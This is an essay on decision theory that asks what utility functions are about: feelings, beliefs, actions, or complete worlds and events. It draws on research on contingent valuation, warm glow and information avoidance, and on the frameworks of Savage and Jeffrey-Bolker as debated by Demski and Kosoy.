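Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch argued in *Valuing Public Goods: The Purchase of Moral Satisfaction* (1992) that people who answer such surveys are buying the feeling of having contributed to a good cause. In a telephone survey in the Vancouver area, they asked one group what it would pay for better rescue equipment and trained personnel, and the median answer was $25. They asked another group about a broad package of environmental services, then about the part devoted to disaster preparedness, and then about the rescue equipment and personnel within that part. The median answers were $50, $10 and $1, so the median for the equipment and personnel was 25 times as high when people were asked about them alone.

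This would make sense if people were buying a feeling, because contributing to one good cause can feel about as satisfying as contributing to a larger one that includes it. Someone who had already paid for the larger cause would have had most of that feeling and would pay little more for a part of it. Kahneman and Knetsch also asked people to rate how satisfying it would be to contribute to various causes, and the ratings predicted how much others were willing to pay for them.

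A related problem is insensitivity to scope: people's answers barely change with the size of the benefit. William Desvousges, Reed Johnson and colleagues (1993) asked people what they would pay to stop migrating birds from dying in oil-contaminated ponds. The average answer was $80 for saving 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If people are paying for the birds, saving a hundred times as many should be worth more than an extra $8, though not necessarily a hundred times as much.

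Michael Hanemann, one of the designers of the *Exxon Valdez* survey, replied in 1994 that the questions had also described the deaths as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population. Respondents who paid attention to the percentages had reason to treat the programmes as similar. In a 1997 review, Carson listed more than 30 studies in which people were willing to pay more for larger benefits, and argued that failures to find this effect mostly came from vague questions or cheap survey methods. A US government panel led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow had concluded in 1993 that well-designed surveys could give courts a reliable starting point for assessing damage, and had asked researchers to test whether people would pay more for larger benefits.

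Even real insensitivity to scope would not prove that people are paying for a feeling. Someone might divide the possibilities into "many birds die" and "many birds are saved" and care only about which one happens. She would pay about the same to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000, even though her utility function is about birds and not her own feelings.

James Andreoni's theory of "warm glow" allows people to value both the cause and their own contribution. In his 1990 model, a person's utility is

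U(x, G, g),

where x is what she spends on herself, G is the total amount that everyone gives to the cause, and g is her own gift. A pure altruist cares about x and G. If the government taxes her $10 and gives it to a charity to which she was already donating $50, she cuts her donation to $40, which leaves both x and G as they were. Someone who also cares about g will cut it by less, because the tax has taken away some of her glow.

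Heidi Crumpler and Philip Grossman (2008) tested for warm glow, the satisfaction people get from the act of giving. For every dollar a participant gave to a charity, the experimenters gave a dollar less, so the charity's total stayed the same. On average, participants gave 20% of their money, and about 57% gave something. Some may have misunderstood the rules or wanted to save the experimenters money, but it is hard to explain this giving by concern for the charity's income.

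By contrast, an experiment by Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm, Lise Vesterlund and Huan Xie (2017) found evidence of only a weak warm glow. It measured how much people reduced their gifts when someone else's contribution rose, starting from both low and high levels of outside support. Donors with a strong warm glow should keep giving even when the cause is well funded. The results fitted a mixture of motives in which concern for the recipients explained most of the giving.

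Butler's point about hunger also applies to the glow, since people seldom feel it after giving money to a cause they think worthless. The glow may increase the amount they are willing to pay and may explain why that amount depends so weakly on the number of birds, but it doesn't explain why saving birds produces a glow.

### Preferring not to know

People sometimes treat their own beliefs as worth protecting. *Information Avoidance* (2017), by Russell Golman, David Hagmann and George Loewenstein, reviews cases in which people know information is available and would turn it down even if it were free. For example, investors check their portfolios less often after the market falls.

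If an agent values only the state of the world, free information never harms her on average, provided nobody else reacts to her having it, because she can always ignore it. Economists explain why people avoid information by letting utility depend on beliefs as well as outcomes. Suppose you get a utility of 1 if your friend is well, as before, plus comfort of √p, where p is the probability you assign to her being well. Your comfort rises with p, but a rise in p adds less comfort than an equal fall takes away.

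Before the letter arrives, p is 0.5 and your comfort is √0.5, or about 0.71. The letter is equally likely to raise p to 0.8 or lower it to 0.2, so your expected comfort if you open it is (√0.8 + √0.2)/2, or about 0.67. Opening it doesn't affect her health, so if you have no further decision to make, you are better off leaving it closed. If your comfort were p, you would expect 0.5 either way and be indifferent. If it were p², opening the letter would raise your expected comfort from 0.25 to 0.34, so you would open it. A utility function that includes beliefs can therefore produce either curiosity or avoidance, depending on the shape of the curve.

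Some people avoid information that would help them plan. A child of someone with Huntington's disease, a fatal and incurable brain disorder, has an even chance of inheriting it, and a blood test can show whether they have. Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey (2013) found that few people at risk took the test before they had symptoms. Untested people tended to be optimistic, and they made decisions about work, saving and children as if they did not have the disease. People who knew they had it behaved quite differently. Fear of losing insurance could explain some of the reluctance to be tested, but not the optimism.

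Ananda Ganguly and Joshua Tasoff (2017) let people pay to avoid a herpes test. Participants were about three times as likely to pay to avoid the test for the more feared type as for the milder one. Someone who cared only about her health would have no reason to pay, and would have more reason to want the test for the more serious infection.

People also avoid information to protect their opinion of themselves. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang (2007) let participants choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each. About three-quarters chose the equal split. In another version, participants couldn't see how their choice would affect the stranger unless they clicked a button, which cost nothing. There was an even chance that the $6 option was also better for the stranger. In this version, 44% did not click, and most of them took the $6. At least some of the generosity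 in the first version seems to have come from a wish not to think of oneself as selfish.

Someone who cared only about her own beliefs would have every reason to accept the experience machine, which supplies whatever beliefs she finds most comforting and removes any memory of having chosen them. Most people in Weijers's classes refused it. But a utility function that covers only the outside world can't explain why anyone would pay to avoid a blood test. A function that covers both beliefs and the outside world can explain both choices, since it allows you to send your friend the medicine and then leave the letter unopened.

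A mixed function also fits choices more easily because it has more terms to adjust. A defender of the observation-grounded account can always suggest another feeling that each choice might have been meant to secure. In the experience-machine surveys, it would have to be a feeling the machine could not supply. People who refused the machine for themselves may have been avoiding unease at the moment of choosing. That explanation works less well for the 73 people who chose reality for Boris, a stranger who would be just as happy either way and would never remember the choice.

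## Values attached to actions and to what an agent can change

In Andreoni's model of giving, a donor gets utility from her own gift, whatever it achieves. Many moral rules have the same form. Someone who refuses to lie may want to avoid lying herself, rather than to reduce the number of lies in the world.

A separate idea is that people can value only what their actions can change. Someone could accept this without attaching any value to actions themselves.

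### A rule against lying

A utility function over actions can be very simple, such as one that assigns −1 to telling a lie now and 0 to anything else. An agent with this function doesn't need to predict the consequences of her words, because the score depends only on what she is doing. If the function instead subtracts a point for every lie that anyone ever tells, she has to forecast how other people will behave.

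The best action differs between these functions when one lie would prevent others. For example, lying today might save you from telling two lies next week or, in a different case, stop five other people from lying.

| What loses a point | Lie today to avoid two of your own next week? | Lie today to stop five lies by others? |
|---|---|---|
| The lie you would tell now | No | No |
| Each lie you ever tell | Yes | No |
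| Each lie anyone tells | Yes | Yes |

If a person wants fewer lies in total, no matter who tells them, then by that standard she should lie herself when that is the easiest way to reduce the total.

The rule against lying also has to take your beliefs, which are internal states, as input. Saying "she's at home" is a lie if you believe she is out and honest if you believe she is in, though your mouth moves the same way both times. A function that took only bodily movements as input could not express the rule.

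Most people who dislike lying also care about consequences. Suppose a pharmacist will sell you your friend's medicine only if you lie about having a prescription, and the medicine raises the chance that your friend is well from 0.5 to 0.9. If your friend being well adds 1 to your utility and lying lowers it by c, you maximize expected utility by lying when c is below 0.4. If c is 1,000, you would refuse to tell that lie, but you would still accept a plan that helped your friend as much and had a one-in-10,000 chance of ending in a lie, because that risk reduces expected utility by only 0.1. Someone who refuses every such plan, however small the risk, violates the Continuity axiom. They prefer "well, no lie" to "ill, no lie", and prefer both to lying, but no gamble between "well, no lie" and lying is exactly as good to them as "ill, no lie", because they consider any gamble that might end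 in a lie worse. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem therefore doesn't provide a utility function for their preferences.

Values attached to actions can also explain choices that look inconsistent. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, discuss an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who likes big apples is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and politely takes the medium one. When only the medium and small apples are left, he takes the small one. No ranking of the apples fits both choices, because he takes medium over small the first time and small over medium the second. But suppose he values the apples at 3, 2 and 1, and the act of taking the biggest one on offer at −5. With three apples, the totals are −2, 2 and 1, so he takes the medium one. With two, they are −3 and 1, so he takes the small one.

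### Wanting and trying to get

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) introduces the most widely held theory of desire with a remark by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe: "The primitive sign of wanting is trying to get." The simplest version of the theory says that to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This implies that a woman who tends to stutter desires to stutter. A better version says that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe is likely to bring it about. This may still be too broad, because a nervous tennis player who believes that a certain serve will produce a double fault may find himself serving that way even though he doesn't want to double fault.

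If desire is a disposition to act, it is hard to see how anyone could value what no action can affect. Anscombe made a narrower claim in *Intention* (1957), where she set aside idle wishing and hoping and discussed only the wanting that explains what people do. As *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) notes, she also held that we can make sense of someone's wanting a thing only if we know what they see as desirable about it. Her example was a man who wants a saucer of mud, and watching him try to get one does not tell us what he sees in it.

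People also fail to try for things they want. *A Refutation of Anscombe's Thesis* describes a smoker so desperate to quit that they would welcome a brain implant, or even a stroke, that might make them quit, but who lacks the resolve to do anything about it. A defender of the theory could reply that welcoming the implant is a sign of a disposition to act, which stronger dispositions usually override.

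That reply does not cover desires that no action could serve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as examples the desire that pi be a rational number, the desire never to have been born, and the desire that a committee decide in your favour regardless of what you do. Some defenders of the theory say these are mere wishes.

Aristotle drew a similar distinction between choice and wish in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He said that we choose only what we think is in our own power, but we can wish for impossible things, such as never dying, and for things our own efforts could not bring about, such as a particular athlete's victory. He added that we wish for ends, such as health, and choose the means to them. Since wishes on this account supply the aims of our choices, calling an attitude a wish gives no reason to leave its object out of a person's utility function.

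A person can also keep the same attitude after losing the power to act on it. Suppose that once you post the medicine, nothing you do can affect whether your friend recovers. If you could value only what you could influence, you would stop valuing her recovery when you posted the medicine, and start again if you heard of a second one. A simpler explanation is that you valued her recovery all along and your opportunities changed. A defender of the dispositional theory can agree, because you were still disposed to act if you came to believe that something would help. On the better version of the theory, then, people can value many things they cannot currently change, though creatures that could never act at all are a harder case for it.

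### The Weather Watchers

Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers in *Mental Reality* (1994). The passage quoted in *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018) describes them as intelligent beings, rooted to the ground and profoundly interested in the local weather. They have sensations, emotions, beliefs and desires, but they cannot act and have no disposition to act. One of them might long for rain, be delighted when clouds gather and be disappointed when they pass.

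If the story is coherent, desire cannot be a disposition to act. One reply is that the Watchers do have such dispositions, since they would bring rain if they could. Milligan objects in *Whimsical Desires* that if we allow conditions this broad, anyone with a desire will always have a matching disposition. The claim that desires are dispositions to act would then place no limit on what the Watchers can value. We would have to know whether a Watcher wanted rain before we could know what it would do with the power to make rain.

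A more serious worry is that Strawson stipulates the desires. Someone who thinks that desire is a disposition to act will say that the creatures in his story have feelings about the weather but no desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a more realistic possibility: people whose neurological injuries have removed their dispositions to act but who can still be pleased or displeased by what happens. It would be strange to say that such a patient no longer wanted her children to be well.

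Strawson himself ties desire to feeling. A simple version of this view, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so and displeasure when it seems not to be. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees that the Weather Watchers example refutes the theory that desires are dispositions to act, but finds little argument for Strawson's positive claims.

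The desire in the example is still for rain, even on a theory based on pleasure. Such a theory therefore doesn't bring back the observation-grounded account, although the pleasure depends on how things seem. Suppose a Watcher enjoys what looks like a downpour and then learns that it was a hallucination. It would be disappointed if it had wanted rain, but not if it had wanted only the experience. Its reaction can therefore show what its desire is about, even though it never makes a choice.

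### What cancels out of every choice

Most people can act, but only on a small part of what they may care about. To see what their choices reveal about the rest, let x stand for everything your options can affect and y for everything they cannot. Suppose your utility function is a sum of a part for each:

U(x, y) = f(x) + g(y)

If a and b are two of your options, the difference between their expected utilities is

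EU(a) − EU(b) = E[f(x) | a] + E[g(y)] − E[f(x) | b] − E[g(y)] = E[f(x) | a] − E[f(x) | b].

The terms for y cancel because y has the same probabilities whichever option you take. Suppose f is your friend's health and g is 100 if a certain stranger is happy and 0 otherwise. Sending the medicine beats doing nothing by 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The difference would still be 0.4 if you valued the stranger's happiness at 0 or −100, so all three utility functions lead to the same choices.

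Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries could reveal g if the stranger's happiness could be the prize. It can't be if y is beyond your influence, because your choice of lottery can't change y. A bet that pays you money if the stranger is happy doesn't reveal g either. Your winnings are part of x, so g cancels again, and the price you would pay for the bet shows how likely you think the stranger is to be happy.

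*The Pointers Problem* applies this to people one will never meet. Wentworth says he values the happiness of some people even though his choices may never significantly influence it, so his choices presumably cannot show how much he values it. His point holds even for a perfectly rational agent.

The terms cancel only if they are separate. Suppose someone wants to maximize the average happiness of everyone who ever lives, and is deciding whether to have a child whose happiness would be 6 on some scale. The child would raise the average if it is 5 among everyone else, and lower it if it is 7. The decision therefore depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Philosophers usually raise this as an objection to caring about the average. Such a person's choices can also reflect values about people long dead, though only mixed with the person's beliefs about them.

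### When belief and value cannot be separated

Suppose you haven't heard from your friend in years and don't know whether she is alive. Sending her a gift is worth 4 to you if she is alive and nothing if she is not. You think the chance that she is alive is 0.5, so sending the gift has an expected value of 0.5 × 4 = 2. Her brother thinks the chance is only 0.25, but sending the gift is worth 8 to him if she is alive, so its expected value to him is 0.25 × 8 = 2. Each of you will send it if it costs less than 2. An observer who sees only whether each of you sends the gift at various prices can work out the product of probability and value, but not either one separately.

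More evidence or a bet might separate them. If you both learned that she was alive, you would pay up to 4 and her brother up to 8. If a pound is worth the same to each of you whether or not she is alive, you would pay up to 50p for a bet that pays £1 if she is alive, and he would pay up to 25p.

Both tests fail if the brother also values money differently depending on whether she is alive. He might have much more use for money if he could spend it on visiting her.

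| | You | Her brother |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that she is alive | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Value of the gift if she is alive | 4 | 8 |
| Value of a pound if she is alive | 1 | 2 |
| Value of a pound if she is dead | 1 | 2/3 |
| Expected value of a pound | 1 | 1 |
| Most you would pay for the gift | £2 | £2 |
| Most you would pay for the £1 bet | 50p | 50p |

For him, a pound has an expected value of (0.25 × 2) + (0.75 × 2/3) = 1, and the bet has an expected value of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so he pays the same prices as you. If you both learn that she is alive, you will each pay up to £4 for a gift that is worth 4 to you and 8 to him, because a pound is now worth 2 to him. In each possible situation, his probability differs from yours by some factor and his utilities differ by the inverse factor, so the product of probability and utility is the same for both of you.

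The standard theorems that derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences avoid this by assuming that an outcome has the same utility whatever the state of the world. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, doubt that such theorems correctly represent people like us, partly because of this assumption. They also argue that the theorems show only that a person can be represented as maximising expected utility. Suppose Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility, then acquires Moriarty's beliefs and utilities while somehow keeping his own preferences. The theorem will still assign him his old beliefs and utilities. Meacham and Weisberg compare such a representation to describing a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, which it is not.

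Someone could learn something about how you and the brother differ by asking each of you how likely she is to be alive, or by seeing how surprised each of you is when she writes. Whether this evidence is relevant depends on what a utility function is supposed to describe.

### Choices as evidence of values

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer behaviour on what people buy. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the basket she bought. Economists who follow this approach do not need to know what goes on in her mind.

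Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a radical version in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). As Dietrich and List describe it, they hold that economic theories should be tested only against evidence about choices, and that a theory's content consists entirely of what it implies about choices. Two theories that imply the same choices are then the same theory. On that view, it makes no difference whether we say that you value the happiness of a stranger you cannot affect. Nor does it matter whether we say that you or the brother values the gift more.

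Dietrich and List reply that this confuses the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists, for example, dig up broken pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Dietrich and List also deny that economists must use only evidence from choices, because scientists often find new kinds of evidence. The economist John Harsanyi wrote in 1955 that we have two indicators of other people's utility, their choices and the satisfaction or dissatisfaction they express.

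Someone could accept the restriction on evidence and still hold that preferences are real. Dietrich and List point out that the phrase "revealed preference" suggests this, since behaviour can reveal a preference only if the preference is something other than the behaviour. They call the view that preferences and beliefs are real mental states mentalism. They argue for it on the grounds that our best theories of economic decisions include functions that play the role of preferences and beliefs. In any normal science, we provisionally accept that what our best theories refer to is real, unless we have reasons to doubt the theories. Physicists accept electrons on this basis, and Dietrich and List argue that economists should accept preferences and beliefs in the same way.

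The polite dinner guest shows why the difference matters. He might be following a rule of politeness, or he might want his host to think well of him. Both explanations fit the two choices he made, but they may predict different choices in other situations. For example, if he wants only the host's good opinion, he should take the large apple when the host is out of the room.

This argument gives less support to values that no choice could reveal. Dietrich and List infer that preferences are real from their role in explaining choices, but g(y) cancels out of every choice and so explains none. They also accept Occam's razor, by which a theory designed only to explain choices would leave g out.

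Dietrich and List's account of mental states raises a further difficulty. Functionalism holds that a state counts as a preference because of the role it plays, which they describe as motivating actions. A value that can never motivate an action does not play that role. Dietrich and List rely only on the weaker claim that playing the role is a sign of a mental state. But *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues that functionalist hypotheses of this kind amount to hypotheses about how inputs lead to outputs. If the only outputs are choices, functionalism can no more accommodate g than Gul and Pesendorfer can.

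Meacham and Weisberg note that beliefs and desires are connected to emotions, perception and memory as well as to preferences, and they find it arbitrary to treat the link with preferences as the one that matters. Someone who knows that cockroaches are harmless may still leave the room to avoid brushing one off her desk, because fear can interfere with how her beliefs affect her actions. If we insisted that people's utilities always match their actions, we would have to count every fear, habit and temptation as part of what they value, and say that a smoker who longs to stop values smoking more than stopping.

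If we allow these other kinds of evidence, we can detect many values that never affect a choice. If you care about people you will never meet, you may be distressed to read that a distant famine was worse than anyone thought, even if it ended before you were born. You may sincerely say that you wish it had never happened. Caring about people in general also explains why you would help a stranger if you could. The hypothesis that you care only about people you can affect would fit the same choices, but it doesn't explain your distress about the famine.

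So a value that no choice could show can still be a value, provided it makes some other difference to the person who has it. If your supposed concern for the famine's victims never affected your feelings, thoughts or words, and would not have led you to help them even if you could, there would be no reason to say you had it. Evidence from feelings, thoughts and words is less precise than evidence from choices. The odds and prices that people accept put different goods on one scale, but distress about a famine gives only a rough idea of what preventing it would have been worth to you. People can also overstate their concern without giving anything up, as they do when answering questions about hypothetical payments.

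## Complete physical worlds or events as the objects of value

Someone who wishes a distant famine had never happened has an attitude towards one event, and a description of that event leaves out almost everything else about the world. Some theories nevertheless assign a number to each complete world and derive the value of an event from the worlds in which it happens. Others assign values directly to events, without using complete worlds. Only the first kind of theory requires there to be a most detailed level of description.

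### Savage's states, consequences and acts

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, analyzes every decision in terms of states, consequences and acts. A state describes the world, "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". A consequence is anything that may happen to the person deciding. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. In his example, you have five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth that may be rotten.

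| | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelette |

In Savage's decision table, the columns are states of the world, which have probabilities, and the cells are consequences, which have utilities. Savage proved that if your preferences among acts satisfy his postulates, you rank acts by expected utility, and your preferences determine both the probabilities and the utilities. He calls consequences "states of the person", but he doesn't limit them to experiences. His list includes money, the well-being of others and the will of God.

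Savage deals with further uncertainty by adding states. If you don't know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette, the table needs four columns. If one decision leads to another, each complete plan becomes an act, such as "break it into the bowl and, if that goes wrong, have toast". Taken to its limit, this method requires you to choose a plan now for the rest of your life, considering everything that might happen. Savage calls that "utterly ridiculous", because nobody could plan even a picnic that way. People have to apply the theory to small worlds, which merge many states of the larger world.

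### What can go wrong in a small world

A small world simplifies consequences as well as states. In Savage's example, Jones can buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep his $1,000. In a small world, one would naturally treat these as three certain consequences. In the larger world, owning the convertible has uncertain results, just as an act does, because its worth to Jones depends on whether he gets his holiday in the sun and whether he falls ill and needs the money. Savage suspected that nobody ever reaches a consequence in the strict sense.

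He then worked out when this simplification is safe. The utilities turn out to be right, because the convertible's utility in the small world equals its expected utility in the larger one. The probabilities can be wrong. Suppose Jones thinks a sunny summer and a wet one equally likely, and having the convertible adds 3 to his utility in a sunny summer and 1 in a wet one, for an average of 2. A ticket that wins him the convertible if the summer is sunny is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to him, and a ticket that wins it if the summer is wet is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. An analyst who assumes that the convertible is worth 2 in any weather will conclude that Jones considers sun three times as likely as rain. In general, the analyst will attribute to him the probability

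Q(B) = P(B) · E[gain | B] / E[gain],

where P(B) is his real probability for the event B and "gain" is what the prize adds to his utility. Here Q(sun) = 0.5 × 3/2 = 0.75. The two probabilities agree only if the prize is worth as much when B happens as when it does not. A similar trade between belief and value allowed you and your friend's brother to pay the same prices for different reasons.

Savage was confident that the condition holds for numbers drawn from a lottery drum, which have no bearing on what a car is worth. He found no general way to check it without describing the larger world in detail. According to *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016), he later said that his discussion of small worlds reflected his awareness of this kind of difficulty.

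Describing consequences in more detail can create a new problem. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, considers someone deciding whether to buy health insurance. Money may be worth more to her when she is ill, so she might describe one consequence as "full income in good health". But Savage's theory allows any consequence to occur in any state, so she would also have to rank an act that gives her "full income in good health" in a state where she is in poor health. To avoid this, she has to describe her consequences by everything that affects what money is worth to a sick person, including help from friends and public services. Bradley doubts that people can often do this.

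### Reductive utility

Savage considered taking the whole history of the universe as the world once and for all, but rejected the idea mainly because it was too vague. Physics might seem to remove the vagueness. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) describes a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, each possible world is a complete configuration of whatever is physically basic, such as quarks or strings. A rational agent's utility function assigns a number to each world, and a computer program could calculate that number from a description of the world. Demski describes the view to argue against it. He had not seen anyone defend it explicitly in writing, but he expected many people to hold much of it.

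On this view, the utility function has to detect everything the agent cares about. If the universe consists of quarks and you value beauty and happiness, your utility function must contain detectors for beauty and happiness that work on arrangements of quarks. In the rule v(p(w)), where w is a finely described world, p is the detector.

Reductive utility also leaves no uncertainty about value once the physical facts are settled. Someone who knew the position of every quark and still wondered whether the outcome was good could only be wondering about something that follows from those positions.

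The third claim means that, for any margin of error, the program prints a number within that margin of the true utility and then stops. A complete description of a world may be infinitely long, but a program that stops has read only a finite part of it, so the unread part cannot make much difference to the utility. This amounts to the continuity condition that Wyeth and Hutter place on utility functions over histories. The usual reason for requiring computability is that an agent has to calculate with its utility function, and a function that no program can compute seems useless for that.

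### Desirability without complete worlds

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed an alternative in the 1960s. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains it for economists. In place of states, consequences and acts, the theory has a single set of propositions, which describe events of every kind: "she is well", "the letter is cheerful", "I send the medicine". If A and B are in the set, so are "not A", "A and B" and "A or B". Every proposition except a contradiction has a probability P and a desirability V. If A and B cannot both be true, then

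V(A or B) = [P(A)·V(A) + P(B)·V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose "she is well at home" has probability 0.3 and desirability 10, and "she is well abroad" has probability 0.2 and desirability 5. By the averaging rule, the desirability of "she is well" is (0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 5)/(0.3 + 0.2) = 4/0.5 = 8.

You can divide the possibilities further without changing this answer. For example, "well at home" might cover "well at home and working", with probability 0.1 and desirability 16, and "well at home and retired", with probability 0.2 and desirability 7. Their weighted average is (1.6 + 1.4)/0.3 = 10, which matches the desirability of "well at home", and the three-way calculation again gives (1.6 + 1.4 + 1)/0.5 = 8. The method works because probability multiplied by desirability adds up across the parts of an event, however the event is divided. Theorists call this property partition invariance. James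 Joyce later built a theory of decision with the same property, and the encyclopedia entry *Savage, Leonard James* credits him with reaching Savage's goal of replacing the grand world with small ones.

Bolker derived both probabilities and desirabilities from preferences. His main axiom says that if you prefer A to B, then "A or B" lies strictly between them. To test whether two equally desirable propositions are also equally probable, you join each by "or" to a third proposition that is better or worse than they are, and see whether the two results are equally desirable. Another axiom requires this test to give the same answer whichever third proposition you use.

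Bolker also assumed that every proposition can be divided further, so none of them describes a single complete world. Broome illustrates this with one of Savage's examples of a consequence, a refreshing swim with friends. You might get cramp during the swim, and if you do, you might drown. How much you want the swim therefore depends on how likely you think cramp and drowning are, and how much you want "a swim with cramp" depends on how likely you think you would be to drown. In the theory, the value of every outcome depends on beliefs about what else is true.

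The desirability you assign to "she is well" therefore depends on both what you care about and what you expect. If you learned that she was probably abroad, so that "well at home" had probability 0.1 and "well abroad" 0.4, the desirability of "she is well" would fall from 8 to 6, even though you would still care about the same things.

For the same reason, it can be a mistake to give a broad outcome, such as "she is well", the same desirability under every option. By convention, a proposition certain to be true has desirability 0. Since "she is well" has probability 0.5 and desirability 8, "she is ill" must have desirability −8. Suppose a clinic abroad would cure her with probability 0.9, and a local doctor with probability 0.8. If you score every cure as 8 and every failure as −8, the clinic gets 6.4 and the doctor 4.8. But a cure at the clinic would leave her living abroad, which is worth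 5, and a cure by the doctor would leave her at home, which is worth 10. With failure still worth −8, the correct scores are 3.7 for the clinic and 6.4 for the doctor. Partition invariance guarantees that any way of dividing up an option gives the same result if you use the probabilities and desirabilities for that option.

### Starting from the agent's concepts

Demski uses the Jeffrey-Bolker framework to argue against all three parts of reductive utility. He starts from what an agent can think about, rather than from what the universe consists of. An agent infers both tables and quarks from its sensory experience, so he sees no reason why its beliefs and values should be about quarks first and about tables only as derived from quarks. An agent that thinks about health can assign a desirability to "she is well" without any procedure for identifying her in terms of quarks. Demski finds it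 hard to believe that people have utility functions, even approximately, but much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

This argument is persuasive about how people think, but a defender of complete worlds can accept it, since v(p(w)) is a valid function even if nobody can calculate it. The defender does have to give up the claim that the agent uses this function when it decides.

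Demski's argument about computability uses the example of a button that you may press on any day. You get 10 if you ever press it and −10 if you never do. A world is an endless string of digits, with a 1 for the day you press the button and 0 for every other day. A program can search the string for a 1 and print 10 when it finds one. If you never press the button, the program searches forever and never prints −10, because no finite number of zeros proves that a 1 isn't coming. No program can compute this utility for every world, so reductive utility rules out the preference, even though it is easy to state and understand.

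An agent that works with events needs only a probability that it will press the button at some point. Suppose the agent starts by giving probability 1/2 to never pressing it, 1/4 to pressing it on day 1, 1/8 to day 2, and so on. After n days without a press, the probability that it ever presses the button is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ).

| Days without a press | Probability of ever pressing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
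| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |

Each of these numbers is quick to calculate, although no program computes the utility function over worlds. Pressing the button is certain to be worth 10, so you would press it on the first day.

Demski doesn't claim that this solves the puzzle of procrastination. He would prefer to replace the fixed rules with logical induction, in which an agent assigns probabilities to claims it has not yet proved or refuted, and revises them so that nobody can easily exploit it with a series of bets. If waiting had some benefit, such an agent might put off pressing the button forever while always believing that it would eventually do so.

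### Kosoy's review

Kosoy, whose work on hidden rewards defines utility over what experiments could reveal, agrees that it is a mistake to tie preferences to the best current physics, because the agent would somehow have to change the domain of its utility function when the physics was revised. But she thinks the Jeffrey-Bolker framework is at best a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent states its propositions and how it updates their desirabilities when it observes something, and then prove that an agent built this way behaves well. She also thinks the problem doesn't require giving up utility functions, since her own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, keeps them.

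The objection about language is serious for anyone who wants to build an agent or model a person, because the framework takes "she is well" as given. It doesn't explain why an agent's proposition is about her health rather than her appearance, so the detector that reductive utility puts in the utility function is still needed to define the agent's vocabulary.

Kosoy also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions when researchers do not yet thoroughly understand the computable ones. She shows, too, that defining utility over events does not always make expected utility computable. Suppose a computer program is chosen at random at the start, and someone presses the button on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. This process is easy to simulate day by day, but the probability that anyone ever presses the button is the probability that a randomly chosen program halts.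 No algorithm can compute this probability, known as Chaitin's constant, to arbitrary accuracy. An agent that cared about the button therefore could not calculate its expected utility, whether its utility function was defined over complete worlds or events.

In a later comment, Demski concedes that he combined several points and "set up a false dichotomy". One could treat utility as a function of complete worlds without requiring it to be computable. He still thinks that an uncomputable function looks strange if utility belongs primarily to worlds, and more natural if the function only summarises expectations about events.

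### Richness and austerity

Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, compare the two frameworks by how well each represents an agent that is part of the world it thinks about. Their richness test requires a framework to contain every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, including those about itself. Their austerity test requires the framework to leave out whatever the agent considers impossible.

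They argue that Savage's theory fails both. It assigns probabilities to states but not to acts, so an agent can have no degree of belief that it will break the egg into the bowl. And because any function from states to consequences counts as an act, the agent has to rank acts such as "nuclear war if it rains, an alien attack if it doesn't", even if it is certain that nothing could connect these events. In the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, "I break the egg into the bowl" is a proposition with a probability like any other, and the agent never has to consider a gamble it believes nobody could set up.

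One reader objected in the comments that Savage's theory can be as rich as anyone likes if we interpret "state", "act" and "consequence" broadly, since they do not have to mean external circumstances and bodily movements. The same reader thought that the Jeffrey-Bolker theory requires more of the agent, which has to rank a highly structured set of objects and not just a list of options.

Another asked what austerity does to thoughts about what would have happened. The authors accept that a strict version rules some of these out, but argue that many are really about the future. If you pick a room that turns out to be empty and say you should have picked the other, you may be learning which room to pick next time. They admit this explanation doesn't fit every such thought.

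A third reader described an experiment whose participant wakes on seven days, each time with no memory of the days before. Money is in one of two envelopes, and which one depends on a choice he has forgotten. The reader argued that no degree of belief in "the money is in envelope 1 today" leads him to act sensibly, so the framework should not admit every proposition that feels meaningful to an agent. The authors replied that "today" needs a precise definition first. The exchange supports Kosoy's complaint, because that definition has to come from outside the framework.

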